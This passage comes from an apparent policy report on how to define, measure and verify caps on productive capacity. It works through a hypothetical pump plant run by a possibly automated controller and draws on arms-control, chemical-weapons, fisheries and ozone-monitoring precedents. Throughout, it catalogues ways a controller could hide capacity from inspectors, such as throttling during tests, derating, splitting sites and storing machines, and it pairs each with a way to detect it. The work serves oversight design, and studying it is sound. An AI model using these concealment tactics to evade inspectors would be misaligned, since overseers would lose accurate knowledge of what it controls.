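| Hours | A realistic schedule with normal downtime | As close to 168 a week as possible |
| Products | The usual mix | The mix can change |
| Work by outside contractors | The usual share | More than usual |
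| How long output must last | As long as normal conditions do | A year or more |

The two measures can differ greatly. In one of the Bureau's examples, a plant with two production shifts and a maintenance shift operates 112 hours a week at full production capability. In an emergency it might approach 168 hours, which is 50% more. An automated plant may already run for most of the week, so longer hours would add less, but switching products and repairing old machines could still add a lot.

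Full production capability is fairer to the plant's owner, since it reflects how the plant would operate in ordinary times. It also suits economic statistics, and the Federal Reserve (2026) is using the Census survey to revise its estimates of American manufacturing capacity. But the emergency measure is closer to what a surge would produce, because a controller that has decided to break a cap has no reason to keep to a normal schedule.

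The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2023) also asks how quickly a plant could reach its emergency level if the government gave it priority. The answers range from less than three months to more than a year. Rules for a capacity cap could usefully include the same question with narrower time ranges, because the Census form puts a plant that could switch in a day in the same "less than three months" category as one that needed ten weeks.

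The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and the plants that make them, needs a definition of production capacity that governments can't easily dispute. The text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, defines it as the yearly potential for making a specific chemical with the process that the plant uses or plans to use. It equals the "nameplate capacity", the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions that maximise quantity. If no nameplate figure exists, the treaty uses the design capacity, a theoretical calculation of the same output.

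A test run has the advantage that both sides can watch it. But a short test can overstate what a plant could produce in a year because it can skip maintenance, and a controller that wants a low figure can run its machines gently during the test. The definition also covers only the process in use or planned, so it leaves out any better process the controller could adopt later.

The right maximum for a capacity cap depends on how long outsiders would need to stop a surge. If they would need three months, the designer should estimate how much the plant could make in three months of hard running. A rate that the plant could sustain for a year would be too low, because machines can go without some maintenance for three months but not for twelve. OPEC+'s "maximum sustainable capacity" has the same drawback, since it must be sustainable for a year.

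### What unit to count in

Every convenient unit leaves the controller some way to add capacity without raising the official figure.

| Unit | Advantage | How a controller could add capacity unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | An inspector can count them | Replace them with faster machines |
| Output per month | It measures what outsiders fear | Run slowly during tests |
| Mass of machinery | It covers machines of different sizes | Build lighter machines |
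| Power supply | Meters and grid connections are easy to find | Use more efficient machines or a hidden generator |
| Floor area | Satellites can see buildings | Pack machines closer together or add floors |
| Money | It allows unlike machines to be added up | Declare lower prices |

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited productive capacity by counting machines. Iran agreed to keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed for enriching uranium at its Natanz plant, according to The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015). The limit specified an early model, the IR-1. Otherwise, Iran could have stayed within the limit while replacing its centrifuges with newer ones that enriched uranium faster. Even a named model can improve, so the deal also required inspectors and Iran to agree on how to measure the machines' performance.

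The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range nuclear missiles, included a limit based on floor area. Each country could place ABM radars around its capital in up to six complexes, each a circle no more than three kilometres across, according to the text quoted by Russian Life (2012). The clause did not limit the number of radars inside the circles.

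For other large radars, the negotiators multiplied a radar's average emitted power in watts by its antenna area in square metres and called the result its potential. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two governments agree, with some exceptions, not to deploy phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) with a potential above three million. A radar with 30,000 watts and a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit, so its builder could double the antenna area only by halving the power. If the limit had covered only one of these quantities, builders could have increased the other without restriction.

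Money is the weakest unit for measuring the capacity of a factory that makes things for itself. In a Census Bureau example, a plant that could make 25,000 items at $4.50 each has a full production capability of $112,500. If the price fell to $3.60, that figure would drop to $90,000, although the plant could still make just as many items. The Bureau lists price changes as a possible reason for a change in capability, so its statisticians can allow for them. But when a controller builds machines for its own use, there is no sale price to use.

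Output per month is the best main unit for a cap on pumps because it relates directly to the harm. But an inspector has to trust a test or a calculation for that figure, so the controller should also provide a list of machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of information in its rules for destroying weapons plants. According to the OPCW, a country's annual plan must give the capacity it will destroy and list the buildings and equipment at each site. If a plant's declared capacity fell by half while its list of machines stayed the same, an inspector would know to ask why.

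### Which equipment to include

A machine under repair can't make a pump today but may be able to next week. The Census Bureau excludes machines that need extensive reconditioning from full production capability, which is sensible for statistics. Under a capacity cap, the same rule would let a controller remove a part from each of 50 machines and report 50 fewer machines.

The ABM Treaty closed this loophole by counting missile launchers, interceptors and radars in almost any condition. Its limits covered components that were operational, under construction, in testing, under overhaul, repair or conversion, or mothballed, according to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. This overstates what a country could use immediately, but neither side had to argue about the condition of each launcher.

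Stored machines are harder to deal with when there are already many of them. The 2015 deal required Iran to cut its IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100 and store the rest under continuous monitoring, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The limit applied only to installed machines, so it excluded about 14,000 stored ones. David Albright, a non-proliferation specialist quoted by The Tower, argued that Iran should ideally destroy the surplus because it could reinstall the machines and restore its original capacity. Monitoring would probably reveal reinstallation but would not slow it. A designer who excludes stored machines from a limit therefore needs to be confident that outsiders could respond before the controller reinstalled them.

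A limit on productive capacity has to define when a half-built machine starts to count. Counting it from the first cut of steel would lead to disputes over stacks of metal, while waiting until it makes its first pump would leave out machines that were nearly finished. Whoever sets the limit can choose a recognisable point in between, such as the arrival of a major component. The same rule can cover spare parts. Ten loose bearings are ordinary maintenance stock, but a complete kit for a pump-making machine should count as a machine.

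A limit on general-purpose machines has to count them by what they could do or by what they have done. Under the ABM Treaty, a radar, launcher or missile counted if its owner built and deployed it for missile defence or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation gave examples of such testing, including firing an interceptor from a launcher and flying a missile against a target that followed the path of a long-range missile. It gave these examples in a unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union had not agreed to.

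At the pump plant, this rule would count every machine of a given type once any one of them had made a pump. The rule is easy to check against production records and does not affect owners of valve machines that have never made pumps. But an automated controller might use simulation to work out how to make pumps without making a test pump, which would have caused the machines to be counted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further back, defining a weapons production facility to include equipment designed, built or used at any time since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making certain chemicals, or for filling weapons. A country can't remove a plant from this category by switching it to fertiliser. Such a rule would be severe for machines that make pumps, because a general-purpose machine that had made one batch would count as pump-making capacity for as long as it existed.

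The Convention's definition excludes facilities that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals concerned. This exemption spares small laboratories, and making chemical weapons remains illegal at any scale. But if a capacity cap had a similar exemption, a controller could evade the cap by dividing a large plant into many small ones, each below the threshold. The cap's designer can prevent this by adding up the capacity of all the sites a controller owns or directs before applying any exemption.

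Machines that make other machines are the hardest to include. If they can't make pumps themselves, they add nothing to measured pump capacity, as in the earlier variant of the pump plant. They need a figure of their own, such as the number of pump machines they could build in a month. ("Small systems that can grow into large factories" considers how small such a group of machines can be.)

### Counting only the slowest item

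Counting everything in a large factory is expensive and gives the controller many details to dispute. If a surge needs one item that takes far longer to obtain than the others, a designer could limit that item and largely ignore the rest.

A nationwide missile defence needed large radars, smaller radars and interceptors. *Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 Christian Science Monitor article, describes the large radar as the one item that a country had to start many years in advance. A country could add the others later. The ABM Treaty restricted where countries could build large radars and how powerful they could be. NTI explains that new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. From there they could detect an attack but would be poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

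In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Colin Powell later sent President Reagan a staff paper on whether to declare it a material breach of the treaty (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1988). All the legal and policy experts whose views the paper reported thought the restriction on large radars was essential, because they took years to build and so gave the other side early warning of a nationwide defence. Most also thought the work already done had reduced that warning time. The radar alone could not have defended the country, but each year of work on it shortened the time needed to complete a nationwide defence.

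The case also shows how an exception for innocent uses can weaken a limit. The treaty allowed powerful radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for this purpose. Satellites had made the building easy to find, but finding it did not establish its use. Twenty American senators argued that its power and its position near missile bases suggested a role in missile defence. In 1989, six years after the discovery, the Soviet government conceded that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

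Suppose each machine in the pump plant needs a precision spindle from an outside supplier, and a new spindle takes six months to arrive. The plant can make every other part in a few weeks. A limit of 120 spindles would keep the plant to 120 working machines, and an inspector would have to count only one kind of part. A controller that ordered more spindles would have to wait six months for them, and someone might discover the order in that time.

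This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the spindle remaining the slowest item to obtain. If the plant learned to make its own in a week, the warning time would shrink from six months to a week, even with the same number of spindles. The ABM negotiators anticipated a similar problem, but they agreed only to discuss specific limits if new systems "based on other physical principles" could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. By the 1980s, American missile-defence planners were proposing infrared sensors to do part of the radars' work.

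A limit on the slowest item therefore works best alongside a broader count. The limit gives early warning at low cost, and the broader count shows how much a controller could do if the warning failed. Relying on the limit alone makes sense only if substitutes are unlikely and the controller can't make the item itself. The second condition will be hard to guarantee in a factory built to make its own equipment.

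### Three counts of the pump plant

Suppose the pump plant has 40 half-built machines in addition to its 200 finished ones, and 30 general-purpose machines that now make valves but could make pumps after two weeks of retooling. All the machines normally stop four hours a day for maintenance. On that schedule a pump machine makes 10 pumps a month, and running round the clock it would make 12. The general-purpose machines would be equally fast once retooled. The hundred spare pump machines are idle on the day of the count.

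| Definition | Machines counted | Pumps per machine | Capacity, pumps per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production capability | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| National emergency production | 230 | 12 | 2,760 |
| All equipment that could make pumps once finished or retooled | 270 | 12 | 3,240 |

The widest definition gives a figure 62 percent higher than the narrowest for the same plant on the same day. If the capacity cap were 2,500 pumps a month, the plant would comply under the first definition but exceed the cap under the other two. The emergency measure includes the general-purpose machines because it allows the product mix to change. It leaves out the half-built machines because it covers only equipment already in place.

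Another problem with full production capability is that it assumes the usual mix of products, so a controller could halve this plant's official pump capacity by using the spare machines to expand the plant. If the spare machines are idle, the plant could use them to make more pumps, and its capacity is 2,000. If they are building new machines, those machines are part of the usual mix, and the plant has time to make only 1,000 pumps.

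### A model definition

The following definition combines the choices above for a plant where outsiders need about three months to stop a surge:

*A controller's pump capacity on a given date is the most pumps a month that its equipment could make for three months, with unlimited labour, materials and power, once any unfinished, broken or unconverted machines were ready.*

Four rules make it specific enough to apply:

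- The equipment includes every machine that the controller owns, leases or directs at any site, whether it is running, idle, stored, broken or under construction. A set of parts counts as a machine once it includes a spindle.
- A machine that makes something else counts if the controller could convert it to pumps within 90 days, even if no machine of its type has ever made one.
- Each type of machine counts at its design rate or the highest rate it has reached in use or in a test, whichever is greater.
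- The controller must also declare how many new pump machines its equipment could build in a month.

By this definition, the plant's capacity is 3,240 pumps a month. Its 200 finished pump machines could also build 48 new machines a month from scratch if they ran round the clock.

The definition tends to overestimate capacity. It counts a badly broken machine as a working one, though an owner who objects can scrap it. It also adds 360 pumps a month for the general-purpose machines, even if their owner has only ever wanted to make valves. A designer who thought this unfair could leave those pumps out and monitor the plant's pump tooling instead.

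The definition still misses some capacity. A machine that needs 91 days of conversion is not counted, and a controller could design its machines to take exactly that long. Better software could raise the rate from 12 pumps per machine to 15 overnight, increasing the plant's capacity to 4,050 without any new parts. The definition covers contractors whose machines the controller already directs, but not those it could hire next week. It also excludes designs for faster machines that nobody has begun to build, which are covered in "Stored designs, know-how and kept parts".

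## Measuring capacity and checking what is declared

Under the model definition, the pump plant has a capacity of 3,240 pumps a month. An inspector can calculate that figure only after finding every machine and learning how fast each one can run, and the controller may want to understate the number of machines and their speeds. Some methods of checking need only production records, while others require a visit or a test run. The more intrusive methods generally produce better estimates, but owners can obstruct them, so it makes sense to begin with the records.

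### Estimating capacity from records

Peak-to-peak analysis needs only total output and the number of machines over several years. The analyst works out the output per machine for each year, assumes that the machines ran at full capacity in the best years, and multiplies the best rate by the current number of machines. Pascoe, Gréboval and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring and Appraising Capacity in Fisheries*, apply the method to an American crab fishery, using boats instead of machines. The catch per boat peaked in 1959 and again in 1968, when it was 23 percent higher. They attribute the increase to better technology and spread it evenly over the nine years. By this measure, the fleet used only 53 percent of its capacity in 1964.

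Data envelopment analysis (DEA) compares each plant with the best performers that use similar inputs. The analyst looks for the mix of plants that would make the most pumps with no more equipment than the plant being assessed. The output of that mix is the plant's estimated capacity.

The table applies both methods to four plants, treating machines and the size of the power connection as the fixed inputs. It assumes that the pump plant opened with 200 machines under its cap and has never made more than 1,000 pumps in a month.

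| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C | Pump plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Power connection, kilowatts | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Pumps made last month | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Best past month, pumps per machine | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Capacity by peak-to-peak | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Capacity by DEA | 1,000 | 800 | 1,350 | 2,000 |

For plant C, peak-to-peak multiplies 150 machines by 8 pumps per machine, which gives 1,200 pumps. In DEA, the best mix is three-quarters each of plants A and B. This mix has 150 machines and 1,200 kilowatts, and makes 750 + 600 = 1,350 pumps. The best match for the pump plant is two copies of plant A, which would make 2,000 pumps.

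Peak-to-peak misses the idle half of the pump plant because output was capped even in the plant's best month. An inspector could reduce this error by asking for the output of each running machine instead of the average for all 200. The 100 running machines make 10 pumps each, which suggests a capacity of 2,000 for the whole plant. But the controller could defeat this check by running all 200 machines at half speed.

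DEA gives the right answer only because plant A is running at full capacity. If caps held plants A, B and C to half their present output, the best of them would make 5 pumps per machine, and the pump plant would again appear to be at full capacity. The comparison therefore needs at least one plant with similar machines whose operator has no reason to limit output. Such a plant may not exist if the controller designs its own machines.

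The calculation also assumes that a plant twice the size of plant A could make twice as much. The version of DEA described by Pascoe and colleagues avoids this assumption by comparing a plant only with averages of the plants in the sample. On that version, the pump plant's capacity would be 1,000, since no other plant makes more. The largest plant in a group is often the one that worries outsiders most, and it is also the hardest to match. Four plants are too few in any case. By a rule of thumb from Pascoe and colleagues, an analysis with two inputs and one output needs at least nine.

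Both methods can also overestimate capacity when something other than choice keeps output low. Peak-to-peak suggests that the crab fleet used only 15 percent of its capacity in 1973, but Pascoe and colleagues think crabs had probably become scarcer. A pump factory that ran short of castings for a year would also appear to be using little of its capacity.

### Counting machines and running them

An inspector can correct false declarations about the number of machines by counting them on the factory floor, and can easily repeat the count. But if the plant has never run at full rate, the count doesn't give a reliable figure for output per machine. The inspector could use the manufacturer's rated speed for bought machines, but no outside manufacturer can supply one for machines the plant built itself.

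A test run supplies the missing rate. Over three days at full rate, the pump plant's 200 machines should make about 200 pumps, compared with about 100 at the usual rate. The agreement would have to specify what happens to the extra 100 pumps, or the controller could refuse the test by arguing that it would break the output cap.

Testing a few machines produces fewer surplus pumps than testing the whole plant, and the inspector can choose which machines to test so that the controller can't offer only its slowest. But only a test of the whole plant would show whether the machines share a bottleneck, such as a single paint line. No test can include half-built machines, so the inspector would have to add those from the count.

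An inspector can check whether a controller is running its machines below capacity during the test by measuring how hard each machine is working. For example, a motor that never exceeds 60 percent of its rated load suggests that the machine could go faster. Fisheries inspectors face the same problem with ships' engines.

### Fishing fleets

Fisheries are the most developed example of measuring capacity under an output limit. Governments have limited catches for decades while fleets could take far more. In 1999 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a plan that called on countries to assess their fleets regularly and prepare capacity management plans by 2005. Experts at an FAO meeting in Mexico City that year suggested data envelopment analysis (DEA) as the best method, because it can handle boats that differ in size and catch several species.

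Fisheries managers use the term "latent effort", the equivalent of latent capacity, for fishing that licence-holders could do but currently don't. Pascoe and colleagues count part-time boats as underused even if their owners don't want to fish more, since an owner could go full-time or sell the boat to someone who would. The model definition treats idle pump machines the same way.

A simple way to measure unused capacity is to compare the days a boat spends at sea with the days it could spend there. The European Commission once assumed 265 possible days a year, so a boat that fished for 172 days used 65 percent of its capacity. Pascoe and colleagues consider 265 too many for much of the fleet because of bad weather and maintenance. If 215 days were realistic, the same boat would have used 80 percent.

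The trend in utilization can be more informative than its level. According to Pascoe and colleagues, falling utilization may mean that managers are restraining the use of capacity but not its growth. In the pump plant's year of pooled building, utilization falls from 50 percent to 10 percent while deliveries stay at 1,000 pumps a month. Pascoe and colleagues also expect illegal fish landings to increase with excess capacity, because owners who can't cover the cost of a boat from its legal catch are tempted to exceed their quota.

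The European Union limits the capacity of its fishing fleets as well as their catches. Each country's fleet has a ceiling on total engine power, in kilowatts, and on gross tonnage, which measures the volume of its vessels. According to the European Commission, a new vessel may enter a fleet only after the same amount of power and tonnage has left it.

This entry rule is simple to administer, and the fleet has shrunk. But the *Study on the European Union's fishing fleet* (2026), from the EU executive agency CINEA, finds that fleets and available fish are still out of balance. A study cited by the campaign group Seas At Risk projects that the EU fleet would remain well below the ceilings even after the most ambitious switch to cleaner energy. A ceiling well above the existing fleet can prevent runaway growth, but it does not shrink the fleet to match the quotas.

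### Engines more powerful than their certificates

An EU ceiling in kilowatts is accurate only if the engine certificates are. In 2019 consultants working for the European Commission tested 68 vessels in 14 member states. Changeur reports in *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels* that the engine exceeded its certified power in 51 percent of the checks. The consultants found indirect signs of non-compliance on 16 percent of the vessels.

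The consultants fitted sensors to the propeller shaft to measure its twisting force and speed, which together give its power. In *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, Siggins (2019) describes how owners and officials made this difficult. On one Irish vessel, the consultants found that someone had tampered with the engine settings before the test, and the master refused to set the propeller blades beyond 72 percent of their full angle, which limited the load on the engine. One French vessel evaded inspection, and the consultants could not carry out any checks in Greece. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland doubted that their fisheries inspectors had the power to carry out such tests.

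The 51 percent figure does not apply to the whole EU fleet. The consultants were following up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish vessel, so they had reason to expect violations in some of the places they looked. But they also suspected that Irish officials had warned owners earlier than agreed, which would have given them time to hide violations. The study is good evidence that false certificates were common in several countries, but weaker evidence of their exact rate.

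In a later investigation, the campaign group Oceana (2025) examined 50 trawlers and purse seiners in the Spanish Mediterranean and concluded that 94 percent appeared to have more power than their certificates stated. Oceanographic reported that the vessels had a combined 14,393 certified horsepower and 32,980 actual horsepower. These totals are less reliable than physical measurements would be, because Oceana campaigns for stricter controls and relied on dockside observation, interviews and official records instead of shaft measurements. If they are roughly right, the boats had more than twice the power that counted toward Spain's ceiling.

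Many false certificates involve derating, in which an engineer restricts a large engine to a lower power. The owner can then register the lower figure and later remove the restriction. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) accepts derating only if nobody can raise the engine's power afterwards. It recommends testing engines before installation and then sealing the settings or protecting them electronically.

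The same standard would be useful for pump machines. A controller might declare that its software holds each machine to 10 pumps a month when the hardware could make 15. If the controller can change the software, the declared limit gives little assurance, so an inspector should count each machine's capacity as 15 pumps a month.

EU countries select vessels by risk, for instance those with unusually powerful engines for their tonnage, then compare their documents and test only the suspicious ones. These documents include position data, fishing logs, sea-trial reports and certificates issued under air-pollution rules. An owner who understates an engine's power therefore has to keep several sets of records consistent, some of which other authorities hold. From 10 January 2028, vessels with an approved device that continuously records engine power will be exempt from the other checks, although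 officials will still examine the recorded data. Continuous recording would show when a boat used more power than its owner had declared, but not extra power that the owner had not yet used.

### Better equipment under a fixed ceiling

Boats can also get better at catching fish without gaining tonnage or engine power. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the research project Sea Around Us, examined more than 50 studies of this "technological creep". They found that satellite navigation, fish finders, echo-sounders and similar equipment raise a vessel's catching power by about 2 percent a year, SeafoodSource reports. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much after 35 years as twenty could at the start. Another estimate is 3.2 percent a year, which would double a vessel's catching power in 22 years.

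| Yearly rise in catching power per vessel | After 10 years | After 20 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% more | 49% more | 35 years |
| 3.2% | 37% more | 88% more | 22 years |

At the lower rate, a country that kept its fleet exactly at a fixed ceiling would thus gain about a fifth more catching power in a decade. To hold catching power constant, it would have to shrink the fleet by about 2 percent every year. The change is easy to overlook because it amounts to only 6 percent over a three-year study. According to the University of British Columbia, where Pauly works, researchers often rely on short studies that count boats and crews but ignore what the equipment on board can do.

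A limit on the number of pump machines would weaken in the same way, possibly much faster. If better software and tooling raised each machine's output by 20 percent a year, then after 3.8 years 200 machines could make as many pumps as 400 could at the start. That rate is illustrative, but a controller able to redesign its own machines could plausibly improve them faster than fishermen replace their electronics. An inspector therefore needs to remeasure the output per machine at regular intervals, and soon after any major change to the machines or their software.

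### Purchases that deliveries can't explain

An inspector can't count machines in an undeclared building, but the controller still has to supply them with materials and power. Suppose each pump contains 50 kilograms of steel and each pump machine contains a tonne. The 1,000 pumps delivered each month account for 50 tonnes. If the hundred spare machines are each building a copy, they finish an average of 20 a month, which takes another 20 tonnes. The plant would be buying 40 percent more steel than its pumps contain.

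Scrap makes the comparison less precise. If the inspector can estimate the plant's scrap only to within 3 tonnes a month, the controller could use that much steel to build three machines a month without creating a clear discrepancy. Fifteen spare machines could do this work and would add 36 machines in a year. Weighing the scrap as it leaves the plant would reduce the uncertainty and make even this slow growth hard to hide.

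Electricity use may give an earlier warning. If building machines takes as much power as making pumps, a plant with all 200 machines running uses about twice as much as one with half of them idle. The controller could hide the extra use from the electricity company by installing a generator, but it would have to buy fuel. Nearly all the energy would also end up as heat, which a thermal camera outside the plant might detect.

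Purchased parts are easier to interpret than steel or electricity because they have fewer uses. If the plant receives 20 spindles in a month and replaces two worn ones, the other 18 need an explanation. The inspector should compare the supplier's sales with the plant's own records, since a controller that hides machines would probably leave their parts out of those records too. Parts delivered to a related company may also end up in the plant.

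Checks on purchases become less useful as a plant makes more of its own supplies. If a controller learned to make spindles, it would no longer appear in the spindle supplier's records, and the steel and power it used would be the only evidence of production. A fall in purchases of an essential part could therefore be as suspicious as a rise if the plant's activity has not also fallen.

### How scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China

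CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out its production by 2010, as Rigby, Park and colleagues explain in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). After that date, no production lines should have been making it for such uses.

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere kept falling, but more slowly after 2012. Scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions had risen. To find out where, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes had grown since 2012. The researchers then used weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled, as they describe in Dialogue Earth.

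The simulations pointed to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this rise at 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. According to Nature Asia, the probable cause was new, unreported production. Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories, but the atmospheric measurements did not identify the factories or industries responsible.

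This method needed no access to the factories and no honest declarations, but it was slow. More than six years passed between the first signs of the increase in 2012 and the publication of its location in May 2019. A hidden factory that doubled its machines once a year would have 64 times as many after six years. Roughly half of the global rise also remained unlocated, and The Conversation (2019) identifies gaps in the monitoring network as a weakness.

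Factories may also have made much more CFC-11 than emissions showed, because foam can hold the gas for decades. The stations could detect a secret plant only because it was operating and some of its product leaked into the air. A finished production line that had never been switched on would have released nothing, yet this is the kind of plant that inspectors need to find to enforce a capacity cap. Pumps don't leak into the atmosphere, so outside monitoring of a pump plant would have to rely on signs of construction and energy use.

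### Warning signs at the pump plant

Each sign below is a reason to investigate, but may have an innocent cause. A combination of signs from independent sources, such as a rising electricity bill and a supplier's record of extra spindles, deserves more weight than several oddities in the controller's own accounts. The inspector will need a legal right to see the relevant records, contact suppliers and visit without notice.

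| Warning sign | What may be happening | Innocent cause to check |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use rises while deliveries stay at 1,000 pumps | Spare machines are building more machines | A new product or a cold winter |
| Steel purchases exceed the steel in pumps, repairs and weighed scrap | Steel is going into machines or parts | Buying ahead of a price rise |
| The plant receives more spindles than it replaces | New machines are nearing completion | A larger repair stock |
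| Spindle purchases stop but machines keep running | The plant has begun to make its own | Use of old stock |
| The number of machines rises and pumps per machine fall | Latent capacity is growing | Spares for breakdowns |
| All machines run well below their motors' rated load | The controller is hiding unused speed | Less wear or lower energy costs |
| Many machines stay "under repair" for months | The controller is keeping them out of the count | A shortage of repair parts |
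| New buildings, cooling equipment or grid connections appear | Undeclared machines are in use or on the way | An expansion into uncapped goods |
| The controller delays visits or won't run machines at full load | It is concealing machines or their speed | A real safety problem |
| Valve customers stop receiving deliveries | General-purpose machines have switched to pumps, and a surge may have begun | Lost orders or a breakdown |

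## Setting the capacity limit to match the output limit

An inspector who has counted the pump plant's machines and tested their speed knows how much the plant could produce, but still needs a limit to compare that figure with. The right limit depends on how many extra pumps outsiders could tolerate and how long they would take to stop a surge in production.

### Working backwards from a tolerable excess

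Suppose outsiders could accept at most 1,500 pumps above the cap and would need three months to notice and stop a surge. The plant must then be unable to exceed its cap of 1,000 pumps a month by more than 500. This limits its capacity to 1,500 pumps a month, or 150 machines making 10 pumps each.

If X is the tolerable excess and τ is the response time in months, the general rule is

machines ≤ (cap + X ÷ τ) ÷ output per machine

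For the pump plant, this gives (1,000 + 1,500 ÷ 3) ÷ 10 = 150.

At the model definition's surge rate of 12 pumps a month, the limit falls to 125 machines. The next few examples keep the ordinary rate of 10 so that readers can compare them with the earlier ones.

The response time is easy to underestimate because it includes more than detection. Outsiders who receive monthly delivery figures may wait a month before seeing a suspicious one. They may spend a second month arguing about whether the figure is a mistake, and a third cutting off the plant's steel or power. If they plan for three months and take six, 150 machines will make 3,000 extra pumps, twice the tolerable number.

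For some goods, even one unit over the output limit would be intolerable. X is then zero, and the formula allows only enough machines for the plant to reach that limit.

### Response times long enough for building

The formula assumes that the number of machines stays the same during a surge. But a controller that has decided to break the output cap has little reason to respect the capacity cap, and it may use the response time to build more machines. The response time should therefore start when the controller breaks either cap.

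With a three-month response time, building more machines doesn't help the controller, because a new machine needs five months to make up for the pumps lost while other machines were building it. Once the response time exceeds five months plus the short time needed to finish the first new machine, the controller can make more pumps by building first. A group of five machines takes a month to build one, so its threshold is six months.

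The next table gives the formula's results for longer response times, assuming that 100 machines keep delivering 1,000 pumps a month while the spare machines do whatever yields the most extra pumps.

| Response time | Machines the formula allows | Largest possible excess, pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 150 | 1,500 |
| 6 months | 125 | 1,500 |
| 12 months | 112 | about 2,150 |
| 24 months | 106 | about 9,600 |

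Cutting the number of spare machines further soon stops working. Suppose the plant has no spare machines and outsiders need ten months to respond. If all 100 machines spend four months building more machines, the plant will have 207, which can make about 12,400 pumps in the remaining six months, 2,400 more than the cap allows over the whole period. Customers would probably complain during the four months without deliveries, which would shorten the response time. If they didn't complain, no limit on the number of machines could keep the excess below 1,500 and still let the plant make its permitted pumps.

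A designer in this position can limit the rate of building. If the plant can add *b* machines a month, it gains *b* × τ machines during the response time, and on average each works for half of it. The limit becomes

machines ≤ (cap + X ÷ τ) ÷ output per machine − (*b* × τ) ÷ 2

With a response time of 12 months, the plant may have 106 machines if it adds one new machine a month, but only 100 if it adds two. One a month is enough to replace 106 machines that each last about nine years, so the slower rate need not prevent ordinary maintenance.

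A written limit on building won't slow a controller that is already breaking the rules. Something outside its control has to limit how fast the plant adds machines, such as a supplier that delivers one spindle a month and never lets the plant stockpile them. If the plant can make its own spindles, outsiders need to respond faster instead. Cutting the response time from 12 months to three would raise the capacity limit from 106 machines to 150, so the plant's owner would also benefit from frequent inspections.

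### Breakdowns, busy seasons and emergencies

The plant needs 120 machines for a 99 percent chance of having 100 in working order each month. A limit of 150 leaves ample room for this, but with a limit of 112 the plant would reach its permitted output in only about two months out of three. If the formula gives a limit below the number needed for reliability, the designer can shorten the response time or require more reliable machines. Raising the limit instead would mean accepting a larger excess.

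Seasonal demand is harder to allow for. Suppose customers want 1,500 pumps in each of three spring months and about 833 in each of the other nine. The yearly total is still 12,000, but the plant needs 150 machines in spring, before any allowance for breakdowns. The formula allows only 133 machines for the rest of the year, when the cap is 833 pumps a month. An inspector could seal the extra 17 machines each summer and release them in spring.

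The plant could instead make 1,000 pumps every month and store the surplus, which would reach 1,500 just before spring. But if the controller released all 1,500 at once, they would use up the whole tolerable excess. Stored pumps therefore have to be subtracted from X in the formula, which in this case would reduce the limit to 100 machines. Keeping the store under outsiders' control would avoid the problem.

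A capacity cap also removes machines that people might need in an emergency. Suppose a flood creates a need for an extra 1,000 pumps a month for six months. A plant with 200 machines could supply all 6,000, while one with 150 would fall 3,000 short. Lifting both caps on the first day would not help, because in six months the new machines would make barely enough pumps to replace those lost while building them. A reserve of 3,000 pumps held by outsiders would cover the shortage, but someone would have to pay for it in advance.

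### One small facility for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits both output and equipment for the chemicals on its strictest list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and acquire no more than one tonne a year, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. With small exceptions, it must make them at a single small-scale facility.

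The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists limits the size of that facility's equipment. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. Without that rule, a vessel that never had to stop for emptying could make far more than its volume suggests.

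The equipment limit is looser than the quantity limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each litre of vessel yields 200 grams of product per batch. With 500 litres of vessels, the facility could make 100 kilograms per batch, or 5.2 tonnes a year at one batch a week. But it would need ten weeks to make the first tonne. A plant with 50,000 litres of vessels could make ten tonnes in a single batch, before an inspector could object.

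The exemption for vessels of 5 litres or less leaves a gap, as the treaty's one-tonne exemption does. A hundred 5-litre vessels would double the facility's volume without counting towards the 500-litre limit, and an automated controller could run them far more easily than a team of chemists could.

### The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran

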